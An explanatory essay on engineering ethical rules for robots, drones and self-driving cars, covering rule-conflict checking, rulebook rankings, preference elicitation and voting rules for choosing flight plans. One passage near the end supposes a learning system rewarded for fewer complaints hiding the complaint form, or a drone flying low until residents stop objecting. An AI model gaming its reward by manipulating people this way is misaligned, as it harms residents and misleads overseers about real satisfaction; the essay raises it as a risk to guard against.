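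LEGOS-SLEEC also tests whether the rules prevent the machine from doing something it is supposed to do. In the same rule set, an unconscious person cannot agree to a call, so the ban applies and the robot never summons help. Calinescu and colleagues limit the ban to people who can respond, so the robot needs a new ability to tell whether someone is responsive. A logic check can therefore lead to changes in the hardware or perception software. In another of Feng and colleagues' examples, a robot has to call for support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the patient within 15 minutes of the call. It must leave within 25 minutes of the fall, so it cannot also stay for the half hour its designers wanted.

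Feng and colleagues tried LEGOS-SLEEC on nine projects, including a tree-disease drone, a dressing robot and a system that keeps drivers attentive. Eight people, among them a lawyer, an ethicist and a psychologist, had written 233 rules for these projects and reviewed them by hand. The tool found 20 situational conflicts and no vacuous ones, and the stakeholders accepted all 20 as real. Each conflict involved two or three rules and depended on two or three of the 20 or more conditions the machine could observe, which helps explain why careful readers missed them. The analysis took less than a minute per project on a laptop.

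The people who wrote the rules also co-wrote the paper, although Feng and colleagues kept them separate from the people who built the tool. The study had no independent list of conflicts to check the tool's results against, so it shows that the tool finds real problems but not what share of them.

### What the tools miss

A check that finds no conflicts doesn't prove that the rules are consistent. SLEEC-TK compares rules in pairs, and three rules can clash even if every pair is compatible. A drone told to land within ten minutes, never to land on private land and never to land on public land can obey any two of these rules but not all three. LEGOS-SLEEC considers all the rules together, but its test for situational conflicts looks for actions that other rules already block. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover what they call transitive conflicts, in which no action is blocked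 this way.

Software also lacks the background knowledge that makes some contradictions obvious to people. When Troquard and colleagues translate the curtain rule into logic, the duty to open the curtains and the duty not to open them become two separate symbols. The logic allows both to be true unless an engineer adds that they exclude each other. The engineer would also have to add that "open the curtains" and "keep the room dark" exclude each other.

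LEGOS-SLEEC can test whether the rules prevent a harm only after a person has described that harm. In the nine projects, these tests revealed 38 real gaps and six false alarms, and telling them apart took discussion. One question was whether it is bad for patients to be able to disconnect the sensors that track their health, which is a disagreement about values that logic cannot settle.

People also have to decide on the repairs, since the tool in Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues' *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) does not yet propose any. A philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor all resolved problems faster with a version that gave clearer explanations than with the old one. The test measured their speed and how much of the explanation they used, but not the quality of their repairs.

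In Silva Junior and colleagues' second example, a patient withdraws part of their consent while sensors are tracking vital signs outdoors. The new consent forbids the tracking, but another rule requires it to continue, and the controller gets stuck. Two experts on software requirements and the system's engineer met to resolve the conflict. The engineer objected that switching off the sensors would compromise the system. The group agreed to anonymise the data and change how the sensors transmit it, and they deleted the rule that restricted outdoor tracking after a change of consent.

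This may be a sensible compromise, but according to the project's own documents, the consent requirement comes partly from healthcare and data-protection regulations. Three technical people therefore removed a rule that implemented the patient's consent, apparently without involving a patient or a lawyer. Keeping legal rules in a separate set that only an authorised person can edit would guard against this.

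### When every option breaks a rule

Even well-drafted rules can leave a machine with no lawful option, as may happen when an obstacle appears in front of a car too late for it to stop. Minimum-violation planning handles such cases by choosing the option that breaks the rules least. Engineers usually define "least" by ranking the rules.

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, developed such a method at the self-driving car company nuTonomy. They treat a rule as a function *r* that gives every possible outcome *x* a violation score *r*(*x*), which is zero if the outcome complies. The choice of score affects how the car behaves. If a speed limit scores 0 for compliance and 1 for any speeding, a car that has to exceed the limit for a moment can't lower its score by slowing down again. If the score is the time spent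 above the limit, slowing down sooner gives a lower score, so the car keeps the violation short.

A rulebook is a set of these rules with an order of priority, which may leave some pairs of rules unranked. It compares two outcomes as follows:

> *x* is at least as good as *y* if, for every rule *r* that *x* violates more than *y* does, there is a higher-ranked rule *r′* that *x* violates less.

If the ranking of rules is complete and has no ties, the car compares its options the way alphabetical order compares words. It starts with the top rule and moves down to the next one only if the options are equal so far.

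Suppose a car comes up behind a lorry that has stopped in the road. The centre line is solid and nothing is coming the other way. The car should leave 1 metre of space when passing the lorry, but it has room for only 0.4 metres if it stays in its lane. The case follows one of Censi and colleagues' examples, but the figures are invented.

| Option | Blocked by the lorry | Shortfall in clearance | Distance over the line |
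|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Squeeze past in the lane | 0 | 0.6 m | 0 |
| Cross the line slightly | 0 | 0 | 0.6 m |
| Cross the line widely | 0 | 0 | 1.2 m |

Avoiding a collision ranks first, but no option causes one, so the lower-ranked rules decide. If getting past the lorry ranks second, then keeping clearance, then not crossing the line, the car crosses the line slightly. It never crosses widely, because that would violate the line rule by more and gain nothing. If getting past still ranks second but the line ranks above clearance, the car squeezes past without crossing. If the line ranks second, clearance third and getting past last, the car waits. Censi and colleagues tested the first two rankings in their planner, and the car's path changed in this way.

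Other engineers have ranked the rules differently. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013), which presents an early planner, treats crossing a dotted line as natural but holds that a car should not cross a solid one. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) ranks the rules about both kinds of line above those about speed, and a car that could not change lanes without a collision stopped.

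Waiting behind the lorry breaks no traffic law, so the car has a legal option. A ranking that sends it over the line puts the passengers' progress above the law, as Censi and colleagues' simplified example does. They deliberately have no category of forbidden outcomes, because a car in trouble must always choose something. That is a good reason to rank violations in an emergency, but not whenever obeying the law is slow. A safer system would first look for options that break no legal or safety rule, and compare violations only if it found none. It should then compare legal and safety violations first, and use comfort and speed only to break ties.

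### Who ranks the rules

Rankings can also build in a moral judgment that few people would notice. In another of Censi and colleagues' tests, a vehicle suddenly appeared in each lane about 12 metres in front of a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second. The car needed about 13 metres to stop, and both vehicles were moving slowly towards it, so braking could not prevent a collision. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the other lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit the other vehicle at a lower speed. The car instead stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way when the rulebook ranked collisions that were the car's own fault as worse than those caused by others.

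The second ranking therefore allows a harder impact if that avoids blame. This may be defensible, since people on the correct side of the road have a claim not to have cars swerve into them. But a manufacturer also has a financial interest in not being at fault. Censi and colleagues conclude that national or global regulations, not engineers, should set such priorities after a public debate. In their view, the only undisputed priority is that human safety comes first.

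The debate would be long. nuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules, and Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. The right order of the rules also depends on the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of driving tests, suggests that an ambulance on duty may put progress above the rules of the road, and that a car in dense traffic should prioritize making its intentions clear.

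Rulebooks also contain rules that are not law. A planner in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) has 25 ranked rules, at least two of which measure how closely the car follows a recorded driver's path. Such rules may make a car drive more naturally, but a regulator who sees a high score for following "the rules" would need to know what those rules are.

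### Exceptions and excuses

Whether crossing the line is illegal depends on the country. Britain's Highway Code, for example, allows a driver to cross a solid centre line to pass a stationary vehicle if the road is clear. The car could then pass the lorry legally, and an engineer who coded the line as an absolute ban would remove a legal option from the permitted set.

A system can represent justified departures from a rule by attaching exceptions to the rule itself. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of research on automated driving, describes a system by Manas and Paschke that places layers of exceptions above basic traffic rules. A monitor can then distinguish a justified departure from an ordinary violation.

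An exception lets the car pass the lorry only in circumstances that lawmakers have named. A ranking gives it more freedom, because the car may then pass for the sake of any higher-ranked rule, including for reasons that lawmakers considered and rejected. Exceptions are therefore better where the law spells them out, while a ranking is more useful in emergencies that lawmakers did not foresee. The survey describes research in which a car chooses the lesser violation when no fully lawful action exists.

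The law also excuses some violations without permitting them. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) turns rules from the Highway Code into a form that a computer can reason about. Its simulation separately determines whether a vehicle broke a rule, whether anyone detected the violation, whether there were mitigating circumstances and what penalty follows. The paper points out that an automated vehicle has no driver who decides to break the rule and answers for it.

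This should make designers wary of letting a machine plan on having its violations excused. *Mind the Gaps* gives the penalty for ignoring a traffic sign as £100 and three points on the driver's licence. A planner that weighed these penalties against the time saved would disobey signs whenever it valued that time at more than £100, since points would have little effect on a car without a driver. That would bring back the trade-offs that a hard limit is supposed to prevent. A court can excuse a violation afterwards, but the machine shouldn't rely on that except in kinds of emergency that the authorities have approved.

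### Vague standards and competing rights

Many legal duties set no numerical limit. For example, a driver may have to keep a "safe" distance, and a drone operator may have to avoid "unreasonable" intrusion. Courts apply such words to the facts of each case, often after the event. Calinescu and colleagues list this kind of ambiguity among the unsolved problems of their method, because stakeholders can interpret the same principle differently and never agree on a requirement. They quote Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can cover every conceivable circumstance.

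A machine can still obey a vague law if its designers choose a cautious reading that stays well inside it. They don't have to reproduce everything a court might decide. Suppose lawyers agree that filming from 100 metres is acceptable and filming from 10 metres is not, but disagree about the distances in between. A drone that always stays at least 100 metres away complies on any plausible reading. If a survey needs a closer view, the drone can refer the question to a person before it takes off.

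This works best when there is time and when doing less is safe. A person can approve a flight plan overnight, but nobody can advise a car that has half a second to brake. Caution can also be dangerous. *ScenicRules* notes that hesitation in dense traffic confuses other road users, so a car that stops whenever it is unsure may cause the harm the law was meant to prevent. For fast decisions, designers have to consult lawyers beforehand and build in their answers, along with a safe fallback for cases they did not foresee. The right fallback depends on the machine. A car can pull over, but a body sensor that stops working may put its patient at risk.

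Rights are harder still, because courts often weigh one against another. For the patient who refuses to let the system notify anyone, a small intrusion on privacy might be justified if it prevents a likely death, but a serious intrusion to avoid a slight risk probably would not be. A strict ranking cannot express this, because putting privacy first would forbid a message however great the danger, while putting safety first would allow any intrusion to avoid even the slightest danger.

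A rulebook can use weights to express trade-offs between rules. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) points out that the usual weighted sum amounts to giving all the rules the same rank, while a strict order gives each rule its own. A designer can combine the two by putting flat prohibitions at the top and, below them, a group of rights that the machine weighs against each other. But someone has to choose the weights, and the choice can change what the machine does. In a lane-change test, Censi and colleagues combined two rules of equal rank, one about changing lanes close to a junction and one about sharp turns. The car took one path when they set the weight of the sharp-turn rule to zero and a different path when they set it to a chosen positive value.

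Using weights to settle questions of rights would replace a court's judgment with a calculation that can't consider what is unusual about the case. Weights seem acceptable for minor matters that come up often, especially if lawyers set them and a court can overrule the result. Overriding a patient's refusal is rare and serious enough that a clinician should decide, with the weights used only if nobody answers in time.

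### Preferences in the doubtful zone

Vague laws also let users' preferences affect how the law is interpreted. Suppose a carmaker lets passengers choose between a "relaxed" and a "hurried" driving profile. The hurried profile may accelerate harder and change lanes more often, which is lawful within limits, but it may not exceed the speed limit, no matter how many passengers want it to. Following distance is less clear, because the law requires a safe distance without specifying a number of seconds. If the relaxed profile stays three seconds behind the car in front and the hurried one stays one second behind, the passenger in effect chooses how to interpret the law, and the driver in front bears part of the risk but has no part in that choice.

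The carmaker can avoid this by first settling on one reading of the law for every profile. If its lawyers and safety engineers decide that two seconds is the least the company can defend as safe in dry weather, two seconds becomes a hard limit, with a longer limit in rain. The passenger can still choose between two seconds and three.

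## How can a system learn what people prefer, and which preferences should count?

A car passenger can choose a following distance by pressing a button, but the residents under a survey drone's flight path have no such control, and most have probably never considered how the drone should fly. Somebody has to find out what they think and store it in a form a computer can use. It also isn't obvious that every preference people report should influence the drone.

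### Four ways of finding out

The cheapest method is a questionnaire, which can reach people who never use the system. Respondents might rate the importance of privacy from 0 to 10. But people often don't know how they would trade one value against another until they face a particular case.

Much of the evidence on this comes from a hypothetical choice in medicine, in which two patients need a kidney and only one is available. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about it. The participants imagined that they sat on a hospital committee, said which facts about a patient should matter, and then talked through three pairs of patients. Many said they gave each fact a weight, but they could say only which facts weighed more, not by how much. Many also confused how they had decided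 with how they thought a hospital ought to decide. One participant first said that the hours a patient could work after the transplant shouldn't matter, which is all a questionnaire would have recorded, but then used them as a sign of quality of life when comparing patients.

Engineers can instead show people pairs of cases, ask them to pick one from each pair and work out the weights from their choices. The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model:

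> ln( P(A) / P(B) ) = Σ β<sub>F</sub> (A<sub>F</sub> − B<sub>F</sub>)

P(A) and P(B) are the chances that the person picks patient A or patient B. F stands for a feature, such as the number of children. A<sub>F</sub> and B<sub>F</sub> are the two patients' values for that feature, and β<sub>F</sub> is the weight the person gives it. For example, a person might give a weight of 0.1 to each year of life gained and 0.5 to each child. If A would gain ten more years than B, but B has one more child, A's weighted total is higher by (10 × 0.1) − 0.5 = 0.5, and the model predicts that the person will pick A 62% of the time.

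The weakness of this method is that several rules can explain the same choice. George and Ozaki (2025), in *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements*, give the example of someone who would rather save one adult and four children from a car accident than two adults, three children and three dogs. This person may put children first, then adults, then dogs. Or they may put the number of people first and, because both groups have five, use the number of children to break the tie. Given a choice between three children and a group of two children and four adults, the first rule would save the three children and the second would save the larger group, so a machine that had learned the wrong rule would make the wrong choice.

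A system can also infer preferences from behaviour, such as complaints or privacy settings, without asking people. (Developers of language models use a method between asking and observing when they train on people's ratings of answers.) But a patient who never changes a privacy setting may be happy with it or may never have found the menu. The system also learns most about its users this way and very little about people it merely affects. If a resident dislikes the drone but doesn't know whom to phone, the system can't distinguish them from a resident who doesn't mind it.

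Discussion is the best way to learn people's reasons. In the interviews, participants counted a patient's time on the waiting list because it showed urgent need, because it meant years of suffering on dialysis, or because the person who had waited longest deserved to go first. These reasons lead to different rules. Some participants who thought about the harm of dialysis counted the wait only once it reached about five years, whereas fairness in a queue seems to make every year count.

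However, a conversation can change the opinion it is supposed to record. Four of the 20 participants changed their minds about whether a feature mattered while explaining their views. Keswani and colleagues think this may be desirable if the new views better represent what people want, though an interviewer could also influence people to change their minds. Interviews are too slow to repeat whenever conditions change. A sensible compromise is to interview a few people first to learn which features matter and why, and then ask many people to choose between cases built from those features.

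### Storing the answers

The simplest record of people's preferences is a ranking. The residents in the drone example rank the lawful plans Y, X, W. Their scores of 5, 4 and 1 for these plans also show that they find X nearly as good as Y and W much worse. RobEthiChor, a system for robots that negotiate, also uses graded scores in its profiles. However, scoring requires people to invent numbers for feelings that may not be so precise.

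Many ethical preferences also depend on the situation. A resident might want the drone to fly high in the nesting season and accept a lower route in winter. Engineers can record this as a conditional preference and link many such preferences in a conditional preference network. George and Ozaki say these networks are perhaps the most convincing way to model preferences, but are harder to compute with than simpler orderings. Building one can also require asking people many questions. If a preference might depend on five yes-or-no circumstances, there are 32 possible situations, and few people would answer a question about each.

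A fuzzy degree is a number from 0 to 1 that represents how well a vague word fits a situation, which is different from how likely something is. A person is quite likely to be wearing socks in winter, but socks contribute little to being "dressed". *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) applies fuzzy degrees to the care robot that opens the curtains on request, unless the user is undressed and not highly distressed. The user gives each garment a degree and chooses 0.8 as the total at which she counts as dressed. One sock (0.12) and a hat (0.11) add up to 0.23, so the robot treats her as undressed.

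The robot then estimates her distress from her age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature. Each rule in its table outputs 0.2 for low distress, 0.5 for medium or 0.8 for high. The robot averages these outputs, giving more weight to the rules that fit her readings better. The result in the example is 0.635. Assadi and Inverardi leave out the arithmetic, but a weight of 0.55 on medium and 0.45 on high would produce that number. The result is above their threshold of 0.6 for high distress, so the robot opens the curtains.

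If the threshold were 0.65, halfway between medium and high, the curtains would stay shut. Fuzzy degrees let the robot handle a vague word, but somebody still has to set the threshold, which decides close cases. The user set the threshold for "dressed", but the engineers set the one for "distressed", which determines whether the robot overrides her privacy. Her pulse might also be high because she has just climbed the stairs, not because she is distressed. Assadi and Inverardi present this as a worked example and did not test it on people.

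### Do people give the same answer twice?

Engineers usually ask each person's preferences only once, which makes sense only if the person would give the same answers later. To test this, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (*On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, 2024) asked people to choose between pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs, six of which appeared in every session with the layout shuffled. Many participants answered too few questions, so the first study analysed 19 of the 30 people it recruited, and the second analysed 52 of 82.

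When almost everyone agreed about a pair, individuals gave the same answer at least 99% of the time. On the three contested pairs in the second study, they departed from their usual answer 12% to 14% of the time. The paper's abstract gives 10% to 18% across both studies. Only five of the 52 people were consistent on all six repeated pairs.

Haste doesn't seem to explain why people changed their answers. On one contested pair, people took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it. People wavered most when the two patients scored nearly the same under their own weights, as the Bradley-Terry model would predict. Some may have been indifferent, but Boerstler and colleagues point out that who gets the kidney still matters to the patients. Close calls also reveal the most about a person's weights, so engineers can't just leave them out.

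*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, had similar results. It recruited 1,410 people and analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. The patients differed in up to eight features, and each session repeated six pairs twice. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and did so more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. Someone who answered six times by tossing a coin would depart from their more common answer about 34% of the time. People were therefore much more consistent than chance, but on the hardest pairs they departed from their usual answer more than half as often as someone tossing a coin would.

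The true figure could be higher, since the people who came back for three sessions may be more careful than those who dropped out. But the participants were members of the public judging invented patients, and a doctor or a resident with something at stake might answer more consistently. Both studies lasted only about two weeks, so they provide little evidence of how people's values change over years.

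### Can a model predict what someone would choose?

Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, models from two sessions with the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs, only slightly more than the 73.4% for models of two different people. Some of the disagreement comes from the method, because models trained on a simulated person who always followed the same rule agreed on only 88.6%. Real people may also follow more complicated rules than the simulated person did, which would make them harder to model even if they never changed their minds.

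The interviews support this explanation. Half the participants used thresholds or other rules that a simple weighted sum cannot express. One treated a patient with one child and a patient with two as equal, reasoning that losing a parent causes enormous suffering in either case. Others thought a patient's children mattered only if they were young. Six of the 20 participants were unsure of their judgments, and some said more information about the patients might change their minds.

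In the larger study, Keswani and colleagues grouped people by how steady their answers and their session models were. A model trained on one person's choices made wrong predictions 16 percentage points more often for the least steady group than for the steadiest, and the least steady group's errors generally grew over time. A stored profile may therefore work well for one resident and badly for her neighbour, so the system should track how often each profile is wrong.

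Asking a language model what people would want may not be a reliable substitute for surveying them. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared people's answers from earlier experiments with those of language models from 2024 and 2025, which newer models have since replaced. In one test, the patients in 14 pairs differed in age, drinking and number of dependents, and each model answered the whole set 60 times. People picked the less popular patient in 17.3% of their answers, while the rates for the eight models tested ranged from 0.2% to 6.2%. In another test, 289 people generally put age ahead of drinking habits but would sometimes choose an older patient over a young heavy drinker with a history of cancer, whereas two of the models chose the younger patient every time.

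The models matched people well on easy pairs, but they often chose the less popular patient on the contested pairs that Boerstler and colleagues had used. They also rarely chose to toss a coin, which people did much more often. Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller models on the choices of 132 people, with 30 cases from each person for training and 10 for testing. The best model's accuracy rose from 58% to 77%, about the same as a simple decision tree's. Its accuracy reached 66% when coin tosses were among the possible answers. The trained models tossed coins more often, but more than 60% of their tosses came in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had tossed a coin.

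Comparing one model with a crowd is a little unfair, because the 17.3% includes disagreement between people as well as individual wavering. But an operator who consulted a model instead of the village would get one confident answer and might never learn that the residents disagreed. Newer models may predict the majority better, but that would not solve this problem.

The evidence suggests that a system should accept "no firm view" as an answer. If a resident's ranking of plans X and Y changes from week to week, the drone could treat them as tied for her and let people with clearer views decide.

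### Which preferences deserve weight?

Even a perfect record of people's preferences might contain some that shouldn't count. The economist John Harsanyi, in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), argued that society should try to satisfy people's preferences but exclude antisocial ones, such as those based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He thought the reason to satisfy other people's preferences is goodwill towards them, and goodwill towards one person can't require anyone to help that person hurt another.

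Removing illegal options doesn't solve this problem, because spite can also decide which lawful option wins. Suppose the drone adds up scores, and W beats X by 19 points to 17. A neighbouring hamlet then joins. It would normally give each plan 4 points, but it gives X 7 because X would annoy a farmer whom everyone there dislikes. X now wins by 24 to 23, whereas without the spite W would have won by 23 to 21.

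Harsanyi's rule of excluding spiteful preferences is hard to apply because a score doesn't show the motive behind a preference. The system would have to ask people for their reasons, and once they learned that spiteful reasons don't count, they would give acceptable ones instead.

The philosopher Jon Elster raised a different concern in *Sour Grapes* (1983): people sometimes stop wanting what they have no hope of getting, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. A patient used to years of neglect may say that she doesn't mind waiting, and a hospital system that relied on her answer would give the lowest priority to patients who had learned to expect little. But if she really is content, ignoring her answer would be insulting. It would be better to offer her an earlier appointment and see whether she takes it.

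The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), distinguished personal preferences, which are about what a person gets, from external preferences, which are about what other people get. In one example, a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, and some people who never swim want the pool because they admire athletes. Dworkin considered counting their preferences a form of double counting, because each swimmer would benefit from an admirer's preference as well as his own. He was especially concerned about prejudice, such as white people's preference for segregation, which seemed to count in favour of a law school's policy of excluding black applicants.

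If engineers applied Dworkin's distinction strictly, few ethical preferences would count, because they so often concern other people or animals. The drone would have to ignore all of the conservation agency's preferences, and the emergency department would have to ignore a patient's offer to let others go first. Excluding only preferences based on contempt for a group would avoid this result and still cover Dworkin's strongest case.

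The main objection to all such filters is that they bring in the designer's own values, since the designer has to decide what counts as spite, prejudice or sour grapes. In the kidney interviews, some participants gave lower priority to patients who had committed crimes or drunk heavily. Others thought it unfair to hold the past against a patient. A designer could delete the first view as resentment, but the people who held it might call it a belief about responsibility. Deleting it would settle the participants' moral disagreement without telling them.

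This is a good reason to filter sparingly, but it doesn't show that designers should never filter. A system that counts every preference also reflects a moral judgment that malice deserves as much weight as kindness. Designers could start by excluding preferences for treating people worse on grounds that discrimination law already forbids, which at least relies on a public decision instead of their own taste. If they want to exclude anything else, they should publish the rule and record what it removed, so that people can object.

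### Revising preferences while the system runs

A system that revises people's preferences while it runs, as Autili and colleagues propose, needs events that trigger a revision. Some triggers are fairly clear, such as the start of the breeding season, the arrival of a new group of residents or a run of complaints. Autili and colleagues warn that triggers are harder to define when people dispute what an ethical requirement means, because nobody can say exactly when the system has stopped meeting it.

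A single unusual answer should not be enough to change a person's profile. Suppose a resident departs from her usual answer 15% of the time, which is within the range that Keswani and colleagues found. If the drone asked her every week and revised her profile after each departure, it would make about eight revisions a year even if her views never changed. If it waited for three departures in a row, and her answers were independent, the chance of a mistaken revision in any three given weeks would be about 0.3%. However, it would then take at least three weeks to respond when she really had changed her mind. That delay is acceptable for a choice between lawful flight plans, but when a patient withdraws consent to monitoring, the system should act immediately.

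Counting answers still can't show whether someone has changed their mind or has just been in a bad mood for three weeks. In the larger kidney study, the steadiest participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have got tired and taken shortcuts. Keswani and colleagues point out that these explanations call for different treatment. If people have learned something, the system should give more weight to their recent answers, but if they are tired, it should treat the change as noise. Choices alone don't show which explanation is right, so the system has to ask. It could show the resident her old and new answers together and ask what has changed. Harsanyi's standard is useful here. He looked for the preferences a person would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a suitable state of mind.

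Frequent updates also give people more opportunities to manipulate the system. If the residents report their true scores for W, X and Y, the totals are 19, 17 and 15, and W wins. If they instead report 0 for W and X and 10 for Y, the totals become 18, 13 and 20, and their favourite plan, Y, wins. A system that revises its profiles every week lets them see the result and try again. An operator could also arrange for friends to register as residents. The system can check who people are and limit how often they may revise their scores, but a strict limit would also delay updates from people whose views have really changed.

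The system might also manipulate people. A learning system rewarded for reducing complaints may make the complaint form harder to find, even though nobody intended this. An operator could ask for opinions only after a quiet flight, or set "accept" as the default answer. The drone could fly low every day until residents gave up objecting, which would produce the sour grapes that Elster described. To guard against this, someone other than the operator should survey residents, starting before the first flight. If complaints later fall, that person can ask residents whether the drone has improved or they have stopped expecting it to.

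## Which decision rule should choose among the lawful options?

Even if the survey was honest and the scores for W, X and Y are as accurate as possible, the residents still prefer Y, while the conservation agency and the operator prefer W. Four common decision rules give three different answers about which plan the drone should fly.

### Four rules

In the formulas below, uᵢ(*x*) is the score that party *i* gives to plan *x*. The fallback is what the drone does if the parties do not agree, and dᵢ is party *i*'s score for it. For now, we assume that every party scores the fallback at 0.

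| Rule | Formula | W | X | Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (rival plans beaten) | *x* beats *y* if more parties prefer *x* to *y* than *y* to *x* | 2 | 1 | 0 | W |
| Highest total | maximise Σᵢ uᵢ(*x*) | 19 | 17 | 15 | W |
| Nash product | maximise Πᵢ (uᵢ(*x*) − dᵢ) | 81 | 168 | 125 | X |
| Worst-off | maximise minᵢ uᵢ(*x*) | 1 | 4 | 5 | Y |

Majority voting needs only rankings, so nobody has to invent numerical scores. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that, for a choice between two options, it is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets one changed vote break a tie. That is a strong argument when a decision affects the voters about equally, but here only one of the three parties, the residents, lives under the drone. The result also depends on who counts as a voter. If 40 households voted separately according to the residents'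 scores in the table, Y would beat W by 40 votes to 2.

Adding up the scores takes account of how strongly people feel. The best argument for it is a theorem Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose each person's choices between risky prospects are consistent in the standard sense, the group's choices are too, and the group is indifferent between two prospects whenever all its members are. Then the group must be maximising a weighted sum of its members' utilities. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights, and X wins if the residents count double. Critics also object that 18 points for the agency and the operator do nothing to compensate the residents, who are different people.

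The worst-off rule answers this objection. Its best-known defender is the philosopher John Rawls, who argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that inequalities are just only if they benefit the people who have least. He was writing about a society's basic institutions and goods such as income, so applying his argument to scores for flight plans is a further step. Still, the residents bear the noise and get little from the data, and it is hard to explain to them why they should settle for 1 point so that others can have 9. The rule's weakness is that it ignores everyone except the person at the bottom, so a plan that scored 4.9, 10 and 10 would lose to Y.

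In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), John Nash proposed choosing the option with the largest product of the parties' gains over the fallback. He proved that this is the only rule that wastes no available gain, treats identical bargainers identically, gives the same answer whatever units each side uses, and keeps the same winner when a losing option is removed. In effect, the rule compares percentage changes. Moving from W to X multiplies the residents' gain by 4, while the agency keeps 7/9 of its gain and the operator keeps 6/9. The product of these is about 2.1, which is above 1, so X wins. Nash's proof covers two bargainers who can also agree on a lottery, and later theorists extended it to larger groups. Lotteries would make little difference here, since the drone would fly X about 96% of the time and W the rest.

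A designer can also choose a compromise between the total and the worst-off rule. *Bayesian Optimization for Building Social-Influence-Free Consensus* (Adachi, Chau and colleagues, 2025) uses a formula that covers both rules and the range between them. It sorts each plan's scores from lowest to highest, gives the lowest a weight of 1, the next a weight of ρ and the one after that a weight of ρ², and takes the weighted average. If ρ is 1, the plan with the highest total wins. As ρ approaches 0, the average approaches the plan's lowest score, which is what the worst-off rule compares. In the drone example, Y wins if ρ is below 0.5, X wins if it is between 0.5 and about 0.69, and W wins if it is higher.

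Adachi and colleagues assume that a facilitator sets ρ in advance, and they argue that choosing one number is easier than choosing a whole rule. It is easier, but a facilitator who had already seen the scores could produce any of the three plans by setting ρ to 0.45, 0.6 or 0.7. The facilitator should therefore have to announce ρ before the scores come in.

Adachi and colleagues also prove that, under any rule of this general kind, some pattern of social influence will change the winner unless everyone already agrees on the best option. If the villagers vote by a show of hands and copy the person who owns most of the land, a fairer formula won't recover what they really think. Adachi and colleagues suggest combining public votes, which are easy to collect, with a few private interviews, which reveal who is influencing whom.

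### Comparing one party's scores with another's

Now multiply all the residents' scores by 4, as if they had used a scale from 0 to 40. Their preferences haven't changed.

| Rule | W | X | Y | Winner | Winner before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (rival plans beaten) | 2 | 1 | 0 | W | W |
| Highest total | 22 | 29 | 30 | Y | W |
| Nash product | 324 | 672 | 500 | X | X |
| Worst-off | 4 | 6 | 5 | X | Y |

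The total and the worst-off rule give new answers because both rely on interpersonal comparability, the assumption that one person's scores can be compared with another's. The total requires only that a one-point difference mean the same for everyone. If the residents add 3 to each of their original scores, the totals become 22, 20 and 18, and W still wins. The worst-off rule also requires the levels to be comparable. The same change raises X's lowest score to 6 and leaves Y's at 5, so the winner changes from Y to X. Changing the units doesn't affect which plan the Nash product selects, because every plan's product grows by the same factor, provided the residents rescale their fallback score too.

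The economist Kenneth Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that, in his view, nobody can say how much stronger one person's preference must be to make up for someone else's opposite preference. Giving everyone the same scale from 0 to 10 doesn't solve this, because one resident may give a 0 to a faint hum while another may save it for a camera outside the bedroom window.

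But people often make rough comparisons of this kind. A triage nurse decides that one patient's pain is worse than another's, and few people would call that meaningless. A designer can make the drone's scale less arbitrary by tying its points to events, so that a 2 means lost sleep and an 8 means a barely noticed flight. Such a scale works better for comparing residents with each other than for comparing them with the operator, whose losses are mostly money.

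### The importance of the fallback

The Nash rule avoids comparing people's scores, but it depends on what happens without an agreement. Suppose the drone would then make one short survey from high altitude, which the residents score at 3 and the other two parties at 2. W would give the residents only 1, so they would be better off with no agreement, and the rule excludes it. (A program has to check for this before multiplying, because two parties' losses multiply to a positive number.) The other two plans come out as follows:

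- X: (4 − 3) × (7 − 2) × (6 − 2) = 20
- Y: (5 − 3) × (5 − 2) × (5 − 2) = 18

X wins. If the residents score the fallback at 4 instead, X gives them no gain, so its product is 0. Y's product is 1 × 3 × 3 = 9, so Y wins. A one-point change in the score on a survey that never takes place therefore changes the flight plan.

A good fallback can also help the party that least needs help. Suppose the operator could hire a plane, which makes the fallback worth 5 to the operator and 0 to everyone else. W then beats X by 36 to 28. Bargaining usually works like this, but the operator's access to a plane isn't a moral reason to disturb the village more. Sometimes the law sets the fallback. If it forbids filming a garden without consent, for example, the fallback is no filming. Where the law doesn't set the fallback, the operator shouldn't either, because whoever sets it has much of the power over the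 result. This is also true when machines exchange offers on people's behalf.

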